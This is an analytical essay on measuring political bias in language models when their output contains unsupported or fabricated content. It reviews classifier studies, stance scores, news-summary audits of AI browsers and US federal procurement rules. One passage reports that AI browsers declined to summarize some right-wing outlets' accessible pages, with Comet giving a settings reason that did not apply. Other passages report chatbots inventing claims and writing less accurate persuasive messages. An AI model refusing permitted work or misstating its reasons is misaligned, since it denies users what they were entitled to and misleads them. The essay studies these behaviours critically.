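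Finally, a classifier labelled each unsupported sentence as left or right. Wang and colleagues trained it on the left-leaning and right-leaning articles in the collection, and it correctly labelled 74% of the articles held back for testing (an F1 score of 0.74). A version with a third label for the centre scored only 0.62, so they dropped that label. They also left sentences about centrist articles out of this step.

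| Model | Share of sentences unsupported | Unsupported sentences called left | From right-leaning articles | From left-leaning articles (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B Chat | 21.3% | 69.8% | 65.5% | about 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 14.2% | 67.0% | 62.8% | about 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.1% | 64.2% | 60.3% | about 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.8% | 66.9% | 61.9% | about 70% |
| All four | about 15% | 67.5% | 63.2% | about 70% |

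The three open models wrote slightly more unsupported sentences about left-leaning articles than about right-leaning ones. DeepSeek's rates were 22.5% for left-leaning articles and 20.7% for right-leaning ones. GPT-4o mini's rates were almost the same for both. Unsupported sentences were most common on contested subjects such as presidential elections, healthcare, immigration and gun control.

The last column of the table follows from other figures that Wang and colleagues published. For DeepSeek, the classifier called 69.8% of unsupported sentences left, and its label matched the article's leaning 57.7% of the time. If *w* is the share of these sentences that came from right-leaning articles, then:

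0.698 − 0.577 = *w* × (2 × 0.655 − 1)

This gives a *w* of 0.39, so the other 61% came from left-leaning articles. The classifier must have labeled about 73% of those as left to reach 69.8% overall.

### Unsupported does not always mean invented

Gu and colleagues report that ANAH-v2 is 89.55% accurate on their own test set and 81.54% accurate on HaluEval, a benchmark they did not use for training. Nobody has validated ANAH-v2 on partisan US news.

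These mistakes matter most for the models with the fewest unsupported sentences. If ANAH-v2 caught 90% of unsupported sentences but also flagged 5% of supported ones, about 19% of DeepSeek's flagged sentences would be false alarms, compared with about 62% of GPT-4o mini's. The left share for GPT-4o mini would then mostly describe sentences that the article supported.

The articles are also very short. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) found that the texts in the Qbias collection average 66 words, so many are probably excerpts. The example Wang and colleagues print, about the basketball player Brittney Griner's detention in Russia, breaks off mid-sentence. If a model added that Griner played for the Phoenix Mercury, the claim would be true, but ANAH-v2 should label it unverifiable.

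### How much the article's leaning explains

The classifier labeled about 70% of unsupported sentences as left-leaning when the article leaned left and 63% when it leaned right, a gap of only about seven percentage points. When given whole articles, it labeled 77% of left-leaning ones and 30% of right-leaning ones as left-leaning, a gap of 47 points.

The much smaller gap could mean that the sentences that models add carry little of their source's leaning, or that the classifier can't detect a leaning in a single sentence. Either way, most of the left share is common to both kinds of article, so the source can't explain it.

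Wang and colleagues attribute this common shift to the models, and suspect that the training text caused it. They point out that four separately developed models all show it. But all four were tested with the same articles, questions, detector and classifier, and a fault in any of these could shift all the results in the same direction.

The paper similarly argues that if Llama's questions had pushed the answers left, Llama itself should have shown the strongest effect, but it showed the weakest. However, all four models answered the same questions, so a slanted question could have affected any of them. Llama's result makes it less likely that the questions pushed the answers left, but does not rule it out.

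### Is 50% the right baseline?

Wang and colleagues tested their results against a baseline of 50%, which assumes that the classifier would label half of the unsupported sentences as left if the models had no lean. As evidence that the classifier is fair, they report that it labeled 53.4% of a balanced set of test articles as left, far below the 64% to 70% for the models' sentences. But that test used headlines and article text, not single sentences written by a chatbot.

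Many such sentences have no political side, such as "Biden met with Griner's wife on Wednesday", but a classifier with only two labels has to label them left or right. If it tends to label a sentence left when the sentence contains no political clues, it will show a left lean in neutral text.

The published shares are compatible with models that add no lean. Suppose 85% of the unsupported sentences are neutral, and the classifier labels 69% of those as left-leaning. Suppose also that the other 15% share the leaning of their article, and the classifier labels them as accurately as it labels whole articles. It would then label 70% of the sentences from left-leaning articles and 63% of those from right-leaning articles as left-leaning, which matches the published shares. The 69% is an assumption, because nobody has measured how the classifier labels neutral sentences, but the 50% baseline also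 rests on an assumption about those sentences.

The classifier may not work well on single sentences. Volf and Simko tested existing classifiers on 12 collections of political text. The best one, from the same family of models as Wang and colleagues' classifier, had an F1 score of 65 out of 100 on the kind of news articles it was trained on. It scored 15, worse than guessing, on GPT-4 statements that averaged 11 words, but 75 on another set of GPT-4 statements that averaged 62 words. Short text may therefore be a bigger problem than machine-written text.

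Errors in political classification can also lean to one side, and which side can depend on the subject. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that every language model it tested tended to label news about elections too far right, while all but GPT tended to label news about race too far left. These were general language models, not specially trained classifiers.

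A default answer can have the same effect. In *ParlAI Vote* (2025), language models used speeches by members of the European Parliament to predict their votes. In unclear cases, the models tended to predict a vote in favour, which produced additional errors for right-wing groups. This default could cause those errors even if the models were not biased against the groups.

### When random error is conservative

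Wang and colleagues reply that random errors by the classifier would pull the result towards 50%, so the real lean should be larger than the one they report. They add that they cannot fully rule out a difference in accuracy between the two sides. Whether their reply holds depends on that difference:

share called left = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *b*)

Here *p* is the true share of left-leaning sentences, *a* is the share of left-leaning sentences that the classifier labels correctly, and *b* is the same for right-leaning ones.

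| True left share (*p*) | Left labelled correctly (*a*) | Right labelled correctly (*b*) | Share called left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 74% | 64.4% |
| 50% | 74% | 74% | 50% |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 67.5% |

When the classifier is equally accurate on both sides, its errors make a real lean look smaller but cannot create one. The last row shows that unequal accuracy can produce the published 67.5% from an even mix.

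The classifier correctly labeled 77% of whole left-leaning articles and 70% of whole right-leaning ones. If those rates also applied to single sentences, the true left share would be about 80%, and the reply would be correct. Wang and colleagues could therefore have underestimated the left share, or their finding could be entirely a product of the classifier, depending on how well it handles text it was not trained on.

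### The comparison that would settle much of this

The classifier could also label the *supported* sentences for comparison. Judging by the published rates, the four models wrote nearly 100,000 of them, in the same style and about the same articles. Wang and colleagues report no such comparison in the main text or appendix.

If the classifier labeled about half of the supported sentences and two-thirds of the unsupported ones as left-leaning, the extra left-leaning content would probably come from what the models added. If it labeled two-thirds of each group as left-leaning, the unsupported sentences would lean no further left than the supported ones. Researchers would have to compare sentences on the same topics and from articles with the same leaning, because unsupported sentences are more common on some subjects than others.

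Human readers could then label a few hundred sentences as left, right or neutral, without knowing which were supported. Comparing their labels with the classifier's would show how often it labels a neutral sentence as left or right.

### Models are less certain when they add something

The evidence on *when* models write unsupported sentences is stronger, because it does not depend on the political classifier. Wang and colleagues measured the three open models' uncertainty about each next word or piece of a word. They used the same entropy formula as semantic entropy, with natural logarithms, but applied it to the probabilities of those words and pieces instead of to groups of answers. The average entropy was 0.639 in unsupported sentences and 0.323 in supported ones. For comparison, a choice between two words has an entropy of about 0.637 when one is twice as likely as the other, and about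 0.325 when their probabilities are 90% and 10%.

A statistical model that used entropy and sentence length had an AUC of 0.78, meaning it would rate a random unsupported sentence as riskier than a random supported one 78% of the time. A one-unit increase in entropy made the odds that a sentence was unsupported about 40 times higher. Supported and unsupported sentences differed by only about a third of a unit on average, which is enough to roughly triple the odds.

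This fits Kalai and colleagues' theory that models guess when they are unsure. A simpler possible explanation is that a model has many choices for the next word when it adds something in its own words, even if it knows the fact well, but few when it repeats an article.

The link between uncertainty and political leaning was much less consistent. One more unit of entropy multiplied the odds of a left label by 2.32 for DeepSeek and 1.47 for Llama. For Mistral, it multiplied them by 0.71, a decrease that could be due to chance. An increase of 0.3 units would raise DeepSeek's left share only from about 70% to 75%. Wang and colleagues could not make a fair comparison with GPT-4o mini because OpenAI's API gives probabilities for only the five most likely options at each step.

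### Arguing for a candidate

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), an AI system argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in chats with more than 2,300 people before the 2024 US election. A Perplexity model with web access rated the accuracy of each message from 0 to 100. Messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than messages for Harris.

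The researchers' regression implies that the gap shrank from about 35 points in the first message to about 9 in the fourth, mainly because the messages for Trump became more accurate. When 12 other models wrote only opening messages, the ones for Trump scored about 49 points lower.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published in *Nature* alongside the study, describes claims for right-leaning candidates as "substantially more inaccurate" across countries and models. That is fair for the US result but overstates the Canadian one. Under ordinary instructions, messages for the right-leaning candidate scored about 6 points lower on accuracy in Poland and only about 2 points lower in Canada. In a Massachusetts experiment on legalizing psychedelic drugs, the two sides' accuracy did not differ significantly.

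Lin and colleagues checked the automated ratings against human judgments. On 207 news articles, a Perplexity model's ratings correlated at 0.79 with the average rating of three professional fact-checkers, whose ratings correlated with each other at 0.62. For each of 80 sample statements, a balanced group of Democrats and Republicans also tended to agree with the model's rating. But news articles differ from persuasive messages, and the group judged Perplexity's ratings rather than rating the statements independently.

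The ratings penalized slant as well as false facts. One paragraph in favour of Harris received 0 out of 100, and the explanation began by calling it "subjective and heavily biased". A difference in these scores therefore does not measure a difference in the number of invented claims.

Wang and colleagues cite this study in support of their own. They argue that a model with a built-in lean to the left makes more errors when it argues for the right because it has to work against that lean. That is possible, but Lin and colleagues' results could also arise because a model asked to promote a candidate repeats the candidate's own claims, and some candidates' claims are less accurate than others'. The large differences between countries suggest that the particular candidates matter, not only which side they are on.

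The two studies also differ on which side the errors favour. In Wang and colleagues' test, the classifier labelled most unsupported sentences as left-leaning. In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, inaccurate claims were more common in messages that promoted the right-leaning candidate. Both results could be correct, because when a model is told to take a side, its false claims will help that side.

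### False claims about German parties

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested whether models correct users' false beliefs about German parties. They used 38 policy claims from Wahl-O-Mat, an official voting-advice tool, on which the parties had stated their positions before the 2024 European elections. They wrote questions that assumed the opposite of those positions. One asked whether voters resented that the far-right AfD did not support permanent border controls, when in fact the party supports them.

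People classified each answer as accepting the false premise, rejecting it or being too vague to tell. GPT-4o treated the parties very differently.

| Party | Position | False premise rejected | False premise accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die Linke | Left | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| SPD | Centre-left | 26.0% | 51.1% |
| CDU/CSU | Centre-right | 26.1% | 50.9% |
| AfD | Far right | 60.5% | 22.5% |

Lachenmaier and colleagues write that this result seems to confirm the widely discussed left bias, but are cautious about the cause. GPT-4o treated the centre-left and centre-right parties almost identically, and it corrected false claims about Die Linke more often than those about either. The model may be imitating people's tendency to challenge controversial claims. Two smaller models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, did not single out the AfD in the same way. Llama rejected false claims about Die Linke slightly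 more often than those about the AfD.

Differences in knowledge don't explain the pattern either. When the researchers asked GPT-4o directly about the parties' positions, it was consistently wrong only on some questions about Die Linke and the SPD, and never on questions about the two right-leaning parties. Where it answered every direct question correctly, it rejected the false premise in all three attempts 57% of the time for the AfD and 52% for Die Linke. Where its knowledge was weak, it did so 25% of the time for the AfD and never for Die Linke.

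This study measures how readily GPT-4o accepts a user's error, so it does not show which way a model's own inventions lean. Correcting an error also doesn't necessarily help or harm the party concerned. For example, the false claim about border controls makes the AfD look more moderate than it is. Correcting it gives an accurate account of a far-right party, which some voters will like and others will not.

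### What current products show

Nobody seems to have repeated Wang and colleagues' test with current leading models. The closest recent work studies news summaries, but its results depend heavily on how leaning is measured. Kennedy and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and found that newer models' summaries collapsed towards the centre. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) used a small trained classifier on summaries by 13 open models and found too little centrist content. The two studies used different models, tasks and classifiers, so neither result disproves the other.

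*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) examined 41,331 summaries of 13,777 US news articles from the AI features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet browser. A language model checked the summaries against the articles and judged that, on average, 82.8% of a summary's sentences were supported, 14.7% were unverifiable and 2.5% were contradicted. Accuracy was almost the same for articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets.

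The unsupported sentences do not seem to have pushed many summaries to one political side. Of the articles that the researchers' language model rated as neutral, 94.7% received a neutral summary. If the unsupported sentences, one in six, had added strongly partisan claims, fewer of these summaries would probably have been rated neutral. When Xia and colleagues read 880 sentences more closely, they found that most errors came from imprecise wording or added background, and that complete fabrications were rare.

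The summaries did treat the two US parties differently in one respect. They toned down 41.2% of articles that favoured Republicans, but only 22.6% of those hostile to them. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Xia and colleagues suggest that articles may express praise and criticism of the parties in different ways. Whatever the cause, a summary can shift an article's leaning without inventing anything, by leaving out or softening what the article contains.

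Xia and colleagues do not report which way the unsupported sentences lean politically, but they have already labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted or unverifiable. If they also rated each sentence's political leaning, with a neutral option, they could make the comparison missing from Wang and colleagues' study, and do so for products that millions of people have on their computers.

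## What can a bias score mean when the content is unreliable?

Bang and colleagues state that they "did not consider the impact of hallucination" when they measured political bias, and call it a significant area for future research. Their method scores a headline the same way whether the event in it happened last week, ten years ago or never. The result can therefore reflect a model's political leaning, the age of its training text or gaps in its knowledge, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

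### Support for same-sex marriage, or memory of a ruling?

The larger version of Llama 2 scored 23 in favour of same-sex marriage and the smaller one 3.3. Bang and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how strongly the models support it, but the larger one also mentioned legalization about twice as often, which may explain part of the gap.

Alternatively, the larger model may have recalled more news about the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that legalized same-sex marriage nationwide. The model's headlines included "Same-Sex Marriage Now Legal in All 50 States" and one about gay couples celebrating legalization. Both describe real events from about nine years before Bang and colleagues published their study. Such reports count as support because they resemble the "pro" references.

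But recall can explain only part of the gap. Suppose legalization headlines had the same average score in both models, and so did all other headlines. The larger model's share of legalization headlines was 17 percentage points higher (32% against 15%). To produce a gap of 19.7 points, legalization headlines would have to score about 102 on average and the others about −14. Yet even a headline identical to a pro reference and unrelated to every anti reference would score only 100. A 40-point difference between legalization headlines and the others is more plausible, and it would account for about 7 of the 19.7 points.

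The smaller model also produced headlines about the ruling, such as "Supreme Court Rules in Favor of Same-Sex Marriage", and often mentioned the Supreme Court, yet its score was low. Some of the larger model's headlines go beyond reporting. "Same-Sex Couples Finally Able to Marry After Long Battle for Equality" describes a real event, but "finally" and "long battle" present it as overdue.

The reference headlines can also be outdated or fabricated, which may affect the bias score. If a model's pro references include invented laws, its ordinary headlines about similar invented laws will look supportive.

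Researchers could estimate the effect of recall by scoring the headlines about legalization separately from the others, using the same references for both models. If the gap between the models were much smaller within each group of headlines, recall would explain much of the original gap.

### Splitting a score by state

A stance score is an average over headlines, so it can be split into contributions from the four states a headline can be in:

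S = Σ *p*ₖ × *s*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the share of headlines in state *k*, and *s*ₖ is their average stance, whose sign shows which side they lean towards. The formula is exact for Bang and colleagues' method if applied before the last step, which removes the sign.

In this invented example, two models have the same average stance in every state but write different mixtures of headlines.

| State | Average stance, both models | Share, model A | Share, model B |
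|---|---|---|---|
| True and current | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| Outdated | 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| Fabricated | 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| Uncheckable | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| **Overall score** | | **0.10** | **0.25** |

Model A's score is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.10, and model B's is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.25. Model B's score is two and a half times as high only because it writes more old news, which happens to favour one side on this topic. Model B fabricates half as often as model A, so a company that switched from A to B to reduce fabrication would seem to have increased political bias.

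Models with equal scores can also behave differently. A model with an average stance of 0.1 in every state would score 0.10, the same as model A. But unlike model A, it would lean to one side even when reporting true and current news.

Four states are still a coarse division. Two models could each produce headlines that are 60% outdated, with one model's outdated headlines covering court victories for same-sex couples in 2015 and the other's covering state bans on same-sex marriage in 2004. The bias scores for those headlines would differ because the headlines describe events from different years.

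### Should fabricated headlines count?

One reason to count fabricated headlines is that people read them. Someone who sees a headline about the UAE legalizing same-sex marriage gets as strong an impression of where the world is heading as if the law existed. Bang and colleagues evaluated the text that models generate partly because it shows how bias reaches users.

Fabricated headlines may also reveal a model's default leaning. If a model consistently favors one side in the court rulings it invents, that preference could come from the model, because no real court decided who won.

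That preference could also come from patterns in the news. Far more countries have legalized same-sex marriage than have repealed it, so phrases such as "becoming first Gulf state to do so" usually follow a legalization. A model that completes this pattern will tend to invent legalizations even if it has no leaning on the issue. To treat invented headlines as evidence of a default leaning, a researcher would need to show that those headlines lean further than real ones of the same type.

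Fabricated and outdated headlines are worth separating because a combined score mixes political slant with the age of a model's training text and gaps in its knowledge. In June 2022, for example, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. A model trained only on earlier text will have learned about decisions that upheld the right, while a newer one will also have learned about the state bans that followed. Their bias scores on abortion could differ even if both would describe any given ruling in the same words.

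An overall score that combines the states is suitable for describing what a reader would have seen on a particular day. Researchers comparing the political leanings of two models need a separate score for each state, because otherwise they could mistake the effect of a newer training cutoff for a political difference.

### Why keeping only true headlines doesn't work

Discarding false or outdated claims can create a lean that was not there. Suppose a model writes 100 headlines, 50 favouring each side. Newspapers covered one side's victories more, so the model's training data contains more about them, and 40 of that side's headlines are true, compared with 10 of the other side's. A researcher who keeps only the true headlines will find that 80% favour the side with more coverage, although the model's list was evenly divided.

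The same filter can hide a real lean. Suppose another model writes 50 true headlines, 25 of which favour the left, and 50 fabricated ones, 45 of which favour the left. Readers see 70 left-leaning headlines out of 100. After filtering, the researcher sees 25 out of 50 and concludes that the model is balanced.

An opinion headline such as "Same-Sex Marriage Undermines the Sanctity of Marriage" causes a further problem because it takes an obvious side but doesn't report an event that a checker could look up. If the researcher drops such headlines, a model that expresses its slant through arguments will look more neutral than one that expresses it through its choice of events.

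Checking errors can add to the distortion. Search often finds no evidence for real local news, so if one side's successes are mostly in town councils and the other's are in national courts, the filter will remove more of the first side's true headlines.

### Better remedies, and what they cost

Researchers can keep every headline and label its state before calculating the stance. Fact-checkers should not know which model wrote a headline or how it scored, since that could influence their judgment. Checking every headline takes a lot of work, though. Bang and colleagues' stance analysis used 110,000 samples from eleven models and ten issues. Checking 200 headlines for each model on each issue would reduce the total to 22,000, enough to estimate a 20% share to within about six percentage points. But if only 2% of a model's headlines were fabricated, a sample of 200 would contain about four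 fabricated ones, too few to tell which way they lean.

With the labels, researchers can *standardize* the scores by applying the same shares to every model. Demographers do something similar when they compare death rates in countries with older and younger populations. If researchers apply the average of model A's and model B's shares (35% current, 40% outdated, 15% fabricated and 10% uncheckable) to both models, each scores 0.175, which correctly shows that they have the same leaning in each state.

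The choice of shares can change which model looks more biased. Suppose model C has an average stance of 0.2 in current headlines, 0.1 in outdated and fabricated ones, and 0 in uncheckable ones. With model A's shares, C scores 0.14 and A scores 0.10. With model B's shares, C scores 0.11 and A scores 0.25. A study that standardizes its results should therefore also publish the average stance for each state.

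A model's score can also be compared with that of real headlines from the same period. For example, a researcher could collect journalists' headlines about same-sex marriage from June 2015 and score them the same way as the model's references. A model's score of 23 would be close to ordinary news coverage if the headlines scored 20, but would mean the model leaned much further than the press if they scored 5.

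Comparing a model's output with news headlines shows how far the model departs from the news, not from neutrality, and the result depends on which outlets the researcher chooses. This week's headlines are a fair comparison for a model with web search, but a model without it should be compared with news from before its training cutoff.

Researchers can avoid most of the checking by supplying the facts. They could give a model 20 real events, ten favourable to each side, and ask for headlines about ten of them. They could then measure selection from the model's choices and framing from its wording. A checker would only have to compare each headline with the supplied event. However, somebody has to decide which events favour which side, and the test can't show what the model would have written about without the list.

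Studies should also report refusals. If a model answers every request for news that favours one party but declines half the requests for news that favours the other, the average stance of its answers could still be neutral. The refusals would be the clearest sign of unequal treatment, but the average leaves them out because they have no stance score.

### Measuring accuracy and slant in the same summaries

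Xia and colleagues audited news summaries from three AI browsers for accuracy and slant. They supplied the facts by giving the browsers articles dated from January 2024 to June 2025. In February and March 2026, an automated program opened each article in each browser and used the built-in summary feature, as an ordinary reader would.

| Browser | Sentences supported by the article | Left-leaning articles with a more neutral summary | Right-leaning articles with a more neutral summary |
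|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 34% | 53% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 21% | 19% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 30% | 28% |

Edge was the most accurate browser but treated the two sides least evenly. A test of accuracy alone would have ranked it first without detecting the imbalance. Accuracy and balance therefore need separate measurements, even when a model is given the full article.

Xia and colleagues also found a possible sign of this uneven treatment in Edge's wording. Edge usually introduced its text as a "clear, concise summary", but sometimes replaced "concise" with "neutral". It did so for 6.6% of articles that favoured Republicans and 1.9% of those that favoured Democrats.

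Some of the difference in how the browsers treated the parties comes from the articles. Criticism of Democrats was often a secondary theme in an article that praised Republicans, so a short summary could easily leave it out. Of the articles hostile to Democrats, 27% also favoured Republicans, while only 14% of those hostile to Republicans also favoured Democrats. The measurements of ideological slant are less certain than those of accuracy. The researchers checked the accuracy labels on 880 sentences and found 94% agreement, but they checked the slant labels on only 25 articles and their 75 summaries and found 80% agreement.

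Nine of the 880 sentences (about 1%) contained a claim with no basis in the article. Each was in a different summary, so 10% of the 90 summaries contained one. Attribution errors were much more common, appearing in 51 of the 163 inaccurate sentences. These can change an article's political slant without inventing an event, for example by giving two people a view that only one of them expressed.

The audit measured faithfulness to the article, which is not always the same as truth. One article gave the wrong title for a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US government scientist. A summary gave the right title, but the researchers had to count the sentence as contradicted by the article.

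The finding that accuracy was similar for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets applies only to outlets that the browsers would summarize. Xia and colleagues had planned to include Breitbart and ZeroHedge, both widely considered right-wing, but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarize their pages. For Breitbart pages, Comet gave the user's or organization's settings as the reason, although the articles were accessible.

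The researchers also removed summaries of pages blocked by a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. Chrome sometimes produced what looked like a valid summary of such a page. Excluding these summaries was reasonable in a study of how browsers summarize articles, but it may have removed cases where Chrome wrote about an article it could not access.

### When the prompt supplies the slant

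Even accurate labels cannot correct for a prompt that pushes a model towards one side. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, compared two ways of writing test prompts. Templated prompts insert a topic into a fixed sentence, such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the other prompts in full, modelling them on real users' messages.

Each set contained 2,700 prompts about six topics, including immigration, climate change and the war in Ukraine. Some prompts were meant to be neutral and others to favour one side. Three language models rated the answers from −2 (complete agreement with one side) to 2 (complete agreement with the other).

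For GPT 5.4 mini, answers to neutral templated prompts were 0.48 points from the centre on average, compared with 0.07 for the complete prompts. Most of the gap came from climate change and the war in Ukraine. When users asked for information about climate change, answers to the templated prompts averaged −1.63, close to full agreement that the problem is urgent, while answers to the complete prompts averaged −0.39. Chalkidis attributes this mainly to the inserted phrase "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which the model seems to have treated as a statement that the problem is serious.

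The lower figure may not be the model's true leaning, because a single model wrote all the complete prompts and may have made them unusually mild. But when three people ranked prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them, they ranked the complete prompts about as high as real ones and the templated prompts lower.

Bang and colleagues' request for headlines is also a template, and some of their topic names could influence the results. For example, supporters of legal abortion use the phrase "reproductive rights" more often than opponents do. The models split evenly on the topic, but the phrase could still have shifted all their scores. Researchers could check this by repeating the test with "abortion" in place of "reproductive rights".

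A prompt can also change a score by changing how many headlines are outdated or fabricated. Asking for "this week's news" may make a model with web search write fewer outdated headlines, and asking for "real" headlines may reduce fabrication. Either change could move the overall score even if the average stance of each kind of headline stayed the same.

A score near zero also needs careful interpretation. *Navigating the digital spectrum* explains that a model can score near the centre of the Political Compass Test by guessing at random or always picking the first option, because those answers cancel out when researchers vary the order of the options. Similarly, a model that mostly writes vague headlines, such as "The Evolution of Same-Sex Marriage Laws", could score close to zero because those headlines have almost no content.

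Chalkidis adds that a neutral rating can mean that an answer presents both sides, takes no position or is ambivalent. An average of zero can also come from answers that lean strongly in opposite directions. Publishing the full spread of scores with the average would at least reveal such opposing answers.

### When accuracy and balance conflict

Chalkidis's climate results are harder to interpret, because an answer that accurately describes the scientific evidence for serious climate risks may also move the score towards the side that considers the problem urgent. The rating scale measures how far an answer agrees with one side, but not whether the facts justify that agreement.

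In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model to prefer true statements also changes its political leaning. They studied reward models, which score answers during training so that a chatbot can learn to produce the higher-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on four collections of true and false statements, covering scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, questions that often produce false answers, and everyday facts.

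The twelve resulting reward models scored 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. Eleven of the twelve gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average, and larger models usually favored them more strongly.

Fulay and colleagues tried to rule out political content in the training data and shared writing style as causes of the lean. They found political content in about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also trained a simple model that used only short sequences of words. If the lean came from a writing style shared by the true statements and the left-wing statements, this model should have shown it too. It did for the everyday facts but not for the other three collections, so style doesn't explain most of the result.

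The experiment does not show that left-wing statements are more often true. Many political statements express values, and science questions cannot settle whether taxes should be higher. The lean also varied by topic, with the models favouring the left most strongly on climate, energy and labour unions but favouring the right on taxes and the death penalty. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have made one side sound more factual on some topics. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that generated statements can introduce bias.

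The study suggests that training for accuracy can move a political score even when the training examples contain almost no politics. The models were small and are now old, and a reward model is only one part of a chatbot's training, so the effect in current chatbots could be much larger or smaller. Still, a developer who trains a model to fabricate less should retest its political leaning afterwards.

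Accuracy and balance can also conflict even when training has no side effects. Suppose courts hand down ten rulings on an issue in one month, and eight favour the same side. If a model reports all ten accurately, its list of headlines will lean to that side. To balance the list, the model would have to leave out real rulings or invent some. Real headlines from the same month are therefore a better comparison than a score of zero.

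### US rules that require both

US federal agencies have to consider both goals when they buy language models. An executive order of July 2025 set out two "Unbiased AI Principles". In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, told agencies how to apply them.

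The *truth-seeking* principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires them to be nonpartisan tools that "do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

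These definitions allow an accurate answer that happens to favour one side, because reporting a fact is not manipulation. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) is stricter. It requires that a model's default answers not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" unless a user requests a particular perspective.

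Read literally, that could conflict with the same clause's requirement for factual accuracy. For example, the correct answer to whether vaccines cause autism is no, which disadvantages the viewpoint that they do. The clause does not state which requirement takes priority. This could matter in practice, because a contractor that fails to fix a violation can lose payment or the contract.

The rules are still changing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, proposed its own clause in March 2026 and revised it in June. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance with the principles, while the June draft required them to ensure it. The June draft also let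 the government run unannounced tests with benchmarks it did not have to disclose in advance.

Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the revised draft, including the section on unbiased AI (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued a version for immediate use on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). According to Robles (2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), it took effect on October 19 and includes some changes that industry groups had requested. The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Vought's memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

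A contractor would find it hard to challenge undisclosed tests, because a small change in wording can make the same model look neutral or biased. To interpret a failed test, the contractor would need the prompts, the model's answers and the test date. It would also need to know whether anyone had checked the facts in those answers. Under the June draft, the government had to reveal its benchmarks only when it used biased output as grounds for action against the contractor.

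The Energy Department's clause calls for accuracy benchmarks and, separately, for bias tests that include *prompt pairs*. A prompt pair makes the same request about two sides, such as a summary of each party's case on immigration. A model could write two equally favourable summaries but invent three statistics in one and none in the other. It would pass a bias test that measures only tone, and a general accuracy benchmark might not include any questions about immigration. Agencies could catch this by fact-checking both answers in each pair and reporting the number of false claims for each side.
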